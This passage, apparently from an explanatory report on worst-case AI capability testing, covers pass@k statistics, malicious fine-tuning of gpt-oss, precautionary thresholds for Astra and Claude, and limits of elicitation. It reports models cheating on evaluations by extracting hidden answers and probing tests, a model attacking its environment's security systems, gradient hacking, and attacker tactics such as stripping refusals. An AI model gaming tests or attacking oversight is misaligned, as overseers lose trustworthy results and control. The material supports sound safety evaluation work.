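The products may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also used GPT-5 itself rather than the version OpenAI made specifically for Codex. METR thought that version was unlikely to have more than doubled the time horizon, which still leaves room for a sizeable improvement.

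Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion in 2026. They studied 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' accuracy and cost on various benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. After they allowed for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model.

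The two findings are compatible because METR measured how long a task its agents could complete with large budgets, whereas the hundredfold difference is in cost. Gundlach and colleagues measured most of their gains against one general scaffold and warn that some specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed their data analysis under their direction, which is another reason for some caution.

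Cost still matters for a worst-case test, because if a better scaffold cuts the cost of each attempt to a hundredth, an attacker with a fixed budget can make a hundred times as many attempts.

Both studies also found signs that the best scaffold depends on the model. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, the same change of scaffold helped some models and harmed others. To find a model's maximum capability, they recommend running it with several scaffolds and taking the best result.

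The computation allowed for each attempt has also become more important. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and that some tasks needed up to 50 million. The agents in METR's 2024 study had stopped improving by the time they had used half a million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

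AISI caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable between models. That makes sense for tracking progress, but a capped score is a poor estimate of the worst case.

According to the news site The Decoder, AISI found that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and makes little difference when feedback is missing or delayed. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

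### Three ways to use repeated attempts

Testers can also run a model many times on the same task. How useful the answers are depends on how someone would choose between them.

Pass@k suits an attacker who can try every answer and see which one works. Best-of-k selection submits a single answer, so it needs a judge to choose one, which could be a person, a program or another model. With a perfect judge, best-of-k does as well as pass@k, but a judge that sometimes picks a convincing wrong answer lowers the score. Majority voting needs no judge because it submits the most common answer.

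Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and its other answers are scattered. After 20 attempts, there is about a 99% chance that at least one answer is right, and a perfect judge would find it. But majority voting becomes more likely to choose the popular wrong answer as the model generates more answers. A tester who reports only the majority-vote score would conclude that the model can't do the task, although an attacker able to check answers would almost certainly succeed.

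Many systems combine these methods. Davidson and colleagues describe AlphaCode, a programming system that generated thousands of solutions, discarded those that failed example tests and submitted ten of the rest. A small version that generated a million solutions did better than one that took about 100 times as much compute to train but generated only a thousand.

### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

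pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose that a model succeeds in 3 out of 10 runs. The obvious approach is to put p = 0.3 into the formula, which gives a pass@5 of 0.83. On average, this method gives an answer that is too low. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard unbiased estimator for n runs with c successes:

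estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the fraction of all groups of k runs, chosen from the n that took place, that contain at least one success. There are 252 ways to choose 5 runs from 10, and 21 ways to choose 5 from the 7 failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 3 successes in 10 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for p goes from about 7% to 65%, so pass@5 could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%. The estimator is also not very informative when k is close to n. Any 8 of these 10 runs must include a success, so the estimated pass@8 is exactly 1. The estimator can't be used when k is larger than n.

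A clean record can be especially misleading. This table shows the chance of at least one success for three different values of p:

| Chance of success per attempt | 20 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see only failures 82% of the time, while an attacker who makes 300 will succeed at least once 95% of the time. After 20 straight failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 14%.

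Testers need to see many failures to rule out an attacker like this. To keep the chance of any success in 300 attempts below 5%, p must be below about 0.017%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 17,500 runs without a success, 58 times as many as the attacker makes. Few testers could do that many runs of a long task, so they usually need another reason to believe that p is low, such as the model's failure on much easier tasks that require the same skill.

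### From one task to a whole test

Most evaluations have many tasks, and testers should calculate pass@k for each one before averaging. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on one task and never on another. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting that average into the formula gives a pass@20 of 88%. The correct figure is about 49%, because the model would still fail the second task after 20 attempts.

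For the same reason, a score on a whole test tends to rise more slowly than the formula for a single task suggests. The model solves the easy tasks early, and the hard ones remain. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

Kazdan and colleagues use this to predict results for more attempts than the testers have made. They assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes and failures on each task. They also use more of the budget on the hardest tasks, because results after many attempts depend mainly on the success rates near zero.

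They tested the method on programming, maths and harmful-request datasets, with 10,000 recorded attempts for each problem. It predicted results for up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than earlier methods. One of those methods, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic graph, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Another consistently underestimated results for large numbers of attempts.

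The predictions still depend on attempts being independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each failure or an agent that uses error messages to repair its code. The dataset also can't show whether the method works for success rates below about 1 in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues say frontier developers may need to predict results for several orders of magnitude more attempts than their study did.

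### Forecasting rare answers

The same mathematics applies to refusals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models with safety training. They used no special wording to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

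An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. Even if it wrongly marked only one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would produce at least one false alarm after 10,000 answers. Still, a model that refuses once may well comply on a later attempt, which is another reason to test capability with a helpful-only version.

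Angell and colleagues also estimated these small probabilities with a method called importance sampling, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the direct method. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the original was a thousand times less likely to write an answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a success. Averaging over all the samples gives an unbiased estimate for the original model. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

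In deployment, people ask different questions, so p varies between queries. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across all queries. A few unusually effective queries can account for most of the risk, and a small test may not include any of them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely the worst queries in a large deployment are to produce a harmful answer. They estimate this probability for each query in a smaller test set and take the ten highest values. After a logarithmic transformation, these values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, and the researchers extend that line to the size of the deployment.

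They tested the method with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

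A tenfold error is large for a release decision, but an estimate with that error is more informative than a test in which nothing went wrong. The method assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers and won't adapt to the model's answers, but a determined attacker would violate both assumptions.

### When an attacker can keep trying

The right value of k depends on how much each attempt costs. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI's work on cyber tasks, reports that a 50-million-token run costs about $10 on average and $60 at most. At the average price, 300 attempts would cost about $3,000, which many of the past attackers in Zhang's study could probably have afforded.

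Repeated attempts are easiest when the attacker can check the results in private. Someone with a copy of the weights can generate thousands of programs and test them on a replica of the target without the developer or the victim seeing the failures. For this attacker, pass@k with a large k is a reasonable measure. In biology, the model can produce a thousand protocols just as easily, but a novice may not be able to tell which one is right, and testing each in a laboratory would take time and materials. The novice's chance of success is closer to best-of-k with a poor judge, or to pass@k with a very small k.

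Failures can also expose an attacker. The provider of a hosted model may notice repeated suspicious requests and close the account, and the owner of a computer network may notice failed break-ins. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failure leads to detection with probability d, and the attacker continues until one or the other happens. The chance of succeeding before being caught is:

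p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, this comes to about 17%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. With no risk of detection, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed.

Testers shouldn't assume that d is high. When AISI ran AI agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event. A developer that uses a small k because it expects attackers to be caught needs to test the detection as well as the model.

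## How a worst-case score decides a release

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers had first tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the attempt in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and say that the results contributed to the decision to release. Their account is unusually detailed for a developer writing about its own model.

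### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm by reporting how frequently the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will modify the model. Their assumed attacker has strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), the ability to collect data on the dangerous task, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense because anyone who could would gain little from OpenAI's release.

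The researchers then trained the model as an attacker might, using the same methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and they did it in two ways. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. The second also trained it in the dangerous field. In biology, it practised specialist questions with a web browser, and in cybersecurity it practised capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program to recover hidden text. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below that threshold and that a little more training would not change this.

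OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had already placed below its High thresholds, to judge whether the fine-tuned model was too dangerous. It also compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models already available to download, to judge what the release would add. The o3 comparison used a helpful-only version in biology and the ordinary version in cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time.

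### What the fine-tuned model could do

One biology test consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero on it because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built extra training data to address that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory, but did worse than o3 on every other internal biology test. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models on the internal tests, but mostly by a small margin. On average across four more tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528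 with a browser.

Malicious fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and remained below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without hints.

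The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking. It did not try to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that training on cyber tasks added so little. They also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's solutions or choose the best of several possible next steps. No extra method added more than four percentage points.

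Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that pass@k on the professional challenges would reach 75% after 367 attempts. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, though probably not while trying to stay hidden on a live system. The score of zero on the simulated networks is therefore more reassuring than the result on the professional challenges. The researchers regard poor performance on those networks as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks by itself.

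### Which way the errors point

The comparison between gpt-oss and its rivals was uneven, because the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. This error exaggerates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals, so it probably did not make the release look safer. But it means the study could not show how dangerous the existing open-weight models were.

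Other limits are more worrying because they could hide what gpt-oss itself can do. The training sets were small and incomplete, and the cyber set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple. An attacker might also train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Some tests also had margins of error several points wide.

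Scoring below o3 suggests that gpt-oss is below the High threshold, but only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly and the tests measure what matters for real attacks. Most of the tests were harmless proxies for steps that an attacker might struggle with.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The comparisons with o3 and with the open-weight models answer different questions. Absolute risk is how dangerous the model is in total, and a developer assesses it by comparing C(M, A), the most that attacker A could get out of model M, with a threshold. Marginal risk is what the release adds to the risk from existing models and tools. If M′ is the best alternative that the attacker can already use, a simple measure of it is:

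marginal capability = C(M, A) − C(M′, A)

Both absolute capability and marginal risk affected the decision to release gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on average, which suggested that its absolute capability was below High. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, which suggested that the release would add little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its previous releases because it could do little about the model once people had downloaded it.

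The choice of baseline, M′, can change the answer. A closed model with good safeguards is a poor baseline for an open-weight release, because even if the two models score the same, the published weights give attackers a capability they could not easily get before. Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on a common baseline.

Small marginal risks can also add up over a series of releases. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 40, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers of open-weight models should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold for biology offers some protection because its 2021 baseline does not rise with each release.

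### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary rating

Less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated another model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks for a user. OpenAI gave it this rating even though the company said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product with this rating.

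OpenAI reports that it elicited capabilities through further training (for example, to make a helpful-only version), scaffolding and prompting. It warned that the results were only a lower bound, since more fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out more capability. Treating the doubtful case as a failure was therefore the consistent choice.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent anyway, with protections that included refusal training and continuously running classifiers. It soon made the same precautionary decision for GPT-5.

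NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls required for a High model. It added that the standard was too vague for an outsider to check such a claim. This is a serious weakness, because a precautionary rating protects people only through the safeguards that follow from it.

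### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A year later, OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt about a higher threshold. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

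On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company now believed the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats this score with caution because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered another published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

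OpenAI's specialists then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies that can work on parts of the problem). They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

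The outside results were less clear-cut. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber skills, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results do not contradict OpenAI's own tests, because one success is enough to confirm an ability. OpenAI had to judge whether the combined results amounted to "many" hardened systems, and it took the pessimistic view that they did.

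### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI also rated Astra High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry. In its general description of elicitation for Astra, OpenAI mentions scaffolding and prompting, and again warns that the results are a lower bound.

Refusals were a particular problem because Astra refused more biology questions than earlier models had. OpenAI reported the scores both as measured and with every refusal counted as correct. The thresholds are based on the performance of human experts.

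| Test | Measured score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra passes the threshold depends on the correction for refusals. The corrected score is probably too high, because Astra would presumably have answered some of the questions it refused wrongly. OpenAI calls this score a conservative upper bound, but that is true only for the effect of refusals, since better elicitation might still raise the score on the questions Astra did answer.

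OpenAI tested Astra for Critical capability in biology with four tasks related to biological design, and ran a helpful-only version on most of them. One task asks a model to predict how small changes affect the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. Neither version reached the threshold on any task. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary, and based several partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

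This is the only conclusion about Astra in biology that still depends on the model being unable to do something, so thorough elicitation matters most here. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology before deciding that it was below a threshold. In its account of the Astra tests, OpenAI describes helpful-only versions but no comparable training on the dangerous skill.

### What OpenAI did once Astra had failed

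OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Reaching the highest threshold delayed parts of its development and release by several weeks and changed what most users would get.

According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version of Astra refuses more advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI at first limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Accounts that seem risky get stricter refusals. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve of these requests, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on detecting abuse across conversations.

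Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these restrictions may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. At the Critical level, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to carry out cyberattacks, so it required "a very high standard for alignment". It also added monitoring that can stop the model when its reasoning or actions look unauthorised.

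One of OpenAI's new tests followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The researchers gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Having failed the capability test, OpenAI needed evidence about alignment, but its evidence fell well short of worst-case assurance.

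### Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and the higher CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

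Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. Failing the test at the lower threshold has become fairly routine. Anthropic assumes the model could help with such misuse and releases it with safeguards the company has already built.

CB-2 is harder to judge, and its wording has changed. According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next threshold. At the time, CB-2 referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that a model now meets CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic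 calls this a clarification, not a substantive change.

The new wording looks harder to meet. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. Such a model seems more likely to meet the old description than the new one.

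Anthropic also handled the doubt differently than it had with Claude Opus 4, when it added extra protections simply because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. A developer can run a worst-case test and still interpret an unclear result optimistically, so the public's protection depends on that interpretation as well as on how hard the testers tried.

### How far a failed test restricts a release

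Of these cases, Claude Mythos Preview came closest to a ban on release. According to Zhang, Anthropic kept the model from the general public because of its cyber capabilities but gave selected users access through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the other cases, the developer added safeguards or limited the most dangerous functions, then released the model widely.

The companies' policies were designed to let a model that crosses a capability threshold be released with safeguards, so such a release doesn't mean the thresholds have no effect. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has many options short of withholding it. But the safety of the release then depends on whether the safeguards work, so they need worst-case testing too. The capability score can only indicate how much harm is possible if they fail.

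### When the weights are public

None of these options would have been much use for gpt-oss if the fine-tuned model had looked as dangerous as ChatGPT agent.

Tse and colleagues address this problem in their 2026 framework for open-weight models. They regard testing under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, and sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that other people have stripped of safeguards or trained to do harm.
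- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as restricting access to vetted researchers or offering the model through the developer's own service while it considers publication.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has assessed the model again.

Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, whose developer, Z.AI, helped write the framework. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to find problems and defenders time to prepare. It does not make the weights easier to control once they are published, so a developer should never publish the weights of a model that is safe only behind monitoring.

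Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to fix after training. But OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose training had no such reduction. The two findings may be compatible, since halving a dataset leaves much of the knowledge in place. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information it finds with a browser, and browsing was one of the main reasons malicious fine-tuning improved gpt-oss's performance in biology.

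The framework recommends more intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. This saves effort, but it can understate a model's risk when the frontier itself is dangerous. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated a closed model Critical in cybersecurity, and an open-weight model could be well below that level and still reach High. The framework's red lines are meant to catch such a model regardless of what other models can do.

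Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. If a developer discovers only after publishing a model that it has reached High, the developer can move it into the red zone but can't recall the copies. Tse and colleagues say the response must then come from everyone else, including the platforms that host the model and the people who defend against its misuse.

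## Whether elicitation gives a true upper bound

OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below its High thresholds largely because the most dangerous version its researchers could build still scored below o3. That judgement treats the testers' best score as an upper bound on what anyone else could get from the model. To justify this, a developer needs an argument with five premises:

1. The testers bring at least as much effort and skill as the attacker would.
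2. If the model underperforms on the test, it also underperforms during the fine-tuning that precedes the test.
3. The fine-tuning penalises underperformance.
4. The penalty removes it.
5. A model that fails the test tasks could not cause the harm.

Clymer's post for Redwood Research details the five premises about fine-tuning, all of which must hold for the argument to work. A developer who was 90% sure of each premise, given that the earlier ones held, would be only 59% sure that all five held. If any of them failed, the model might still be harmless, but the test would not have shown it.

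When the danger comes from a human attacker, the argument depends mostly on effort and the choice of tasks. If the model itself might cause the harm, the developer needs all five premises.

### Whether the testers try as hard as the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish upper bounds on its capabilities. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a model is performing at its best. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model may let it succeed at a task it used to fail.

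In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Naptime, a later project, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who had multiplied the original score by ten to be safe would have set the limit at 50%, which is still too low.

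Gains that large are not typical. Further elicitation added far less to the scores of METR's GPT-4 agent and to gpt-oss's cyber scores. Large gains are probably more common when the first test gave the model little support. But a tester can't always tell from a low score whether more elicitation would raise it a lot.

Barnett and Thiergart also worry about what a model might learn while it works. A model looks safe if it narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task when each is tested separately. But if it is given the whole task, it might pick up the missing skills from what it reads and tries along the way.

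The usual reply is that testers have an advantage over most attackers, because testers can fine-tune a helpful-only model while most attackers have only an ordinary account. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that this could work in principle for human misuse, but thought the tests of 2024 were extremely likely to be missing important threats or failing to bring out what models could do.

The advantage lasts only as long as attackers can't get the weights. The bound on what a criminal can do with a hosted model therefore depends on the developer's security as well as its testing. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed determined states could already steal frontier weights. A state's own specialists might also be better at elicitation than the testers, and outsiders can't judge how much better because that information is classified. States may have little reason to bother while models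 are no better than their own staff, but they have more reason as models improve or make attacks easier to automate.

### Hubinger's case for reliable tests

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was more confident, arguing in 2023 that developers could make capability tests reliable with fine-tuning and careful engineering. According to Clymer, Hubinger's main exception is gradient hacking, in which a model strategically interferes with its own training.

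Critics replied that people keep inventing new elicitation techniques, often without warning, and that a system built around a model can do much more than the model alone. A developer's testers have to anticipate what everyone who will ever use the model might come up with, and being able to fine-tune it probably doesn't make up for that. On this view, it might take years of research to find out whether Hubinger was right.

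Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong but still thought the problem was manageable. Scaffolding had added little compared with training larger models. Testers could also measure the skills that make scaffolds effective, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors, without building every possible scaffold. Once a model had those skills, the developer could restrict it to internal use and a few partners whose scaffolds the developer could test directly. He considered this option the most important.

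Later models have weakened the claim about scaffolding. Hubinger's example of a technique that seldom helped much was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A year later OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length in this way, and long written reasoning is now central to how the strongest models work. Restricting access is more reliable, because the developer doesn't have to predict what people will invent. But it doesn't work for models with open weights, and few companies want to keep their best model from most of their customers.

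The first o1 models also showed that testers can run out of time before they find the limits of a new kind of model. In 2024 METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had already evaluated, but said that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had already raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended. With earlier models, though, only about half of the failures that METR classed as spurious had been fixable with a small amount of effort. Still, testers cannot infer much about where a score would have stopped if it was rising when they ran out of time.

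### When the tasks run out

By 2026 METR's problem was instead that its tasks were too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test would take a person 16 hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. A model that can do most of the longest tasks might also manage tasks twice as long or twenty times as long, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

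Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the test can no longer measure improvement only if a 50% success rate is enough. If models must succeed 80% or 95% of the time, they still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks. That matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a model with their work. It is less reassuring when an attacker can try again, since three independent attempts at 50% give an 88% chance of at least one success.

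Real attempts are not fully independent, however. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and always failed on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest, so retrying helps only with those tasks.

Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

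| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. When the model cheats on a run, we can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Counting it as a success is the cautious choice for an upper bound, but it produces a number far outside the range the tasks can measure.

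METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but the bound came mostly from evidence outside METR's own test. Outsiders also have to take some of that evidence on trust. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

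METR had earlier used trends this way in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months. It based the estimate on experience with earlier systems and on a trend it described as relatively predictable.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can forecast dangerous capabilities reliably. Developers often look for precursors, which are easier skills that they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one. But past trends can't rule out that the dangerous skill will follow before the next scheduled test, or that it will appear at the same time as its precursor, for instance because one improvement in elicitation brings out both.

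Longer tasks can temporarily raise the limit on what the tests can measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, so the 16-hour limit applies to the older set. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

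### Whether underperformance shows up in training

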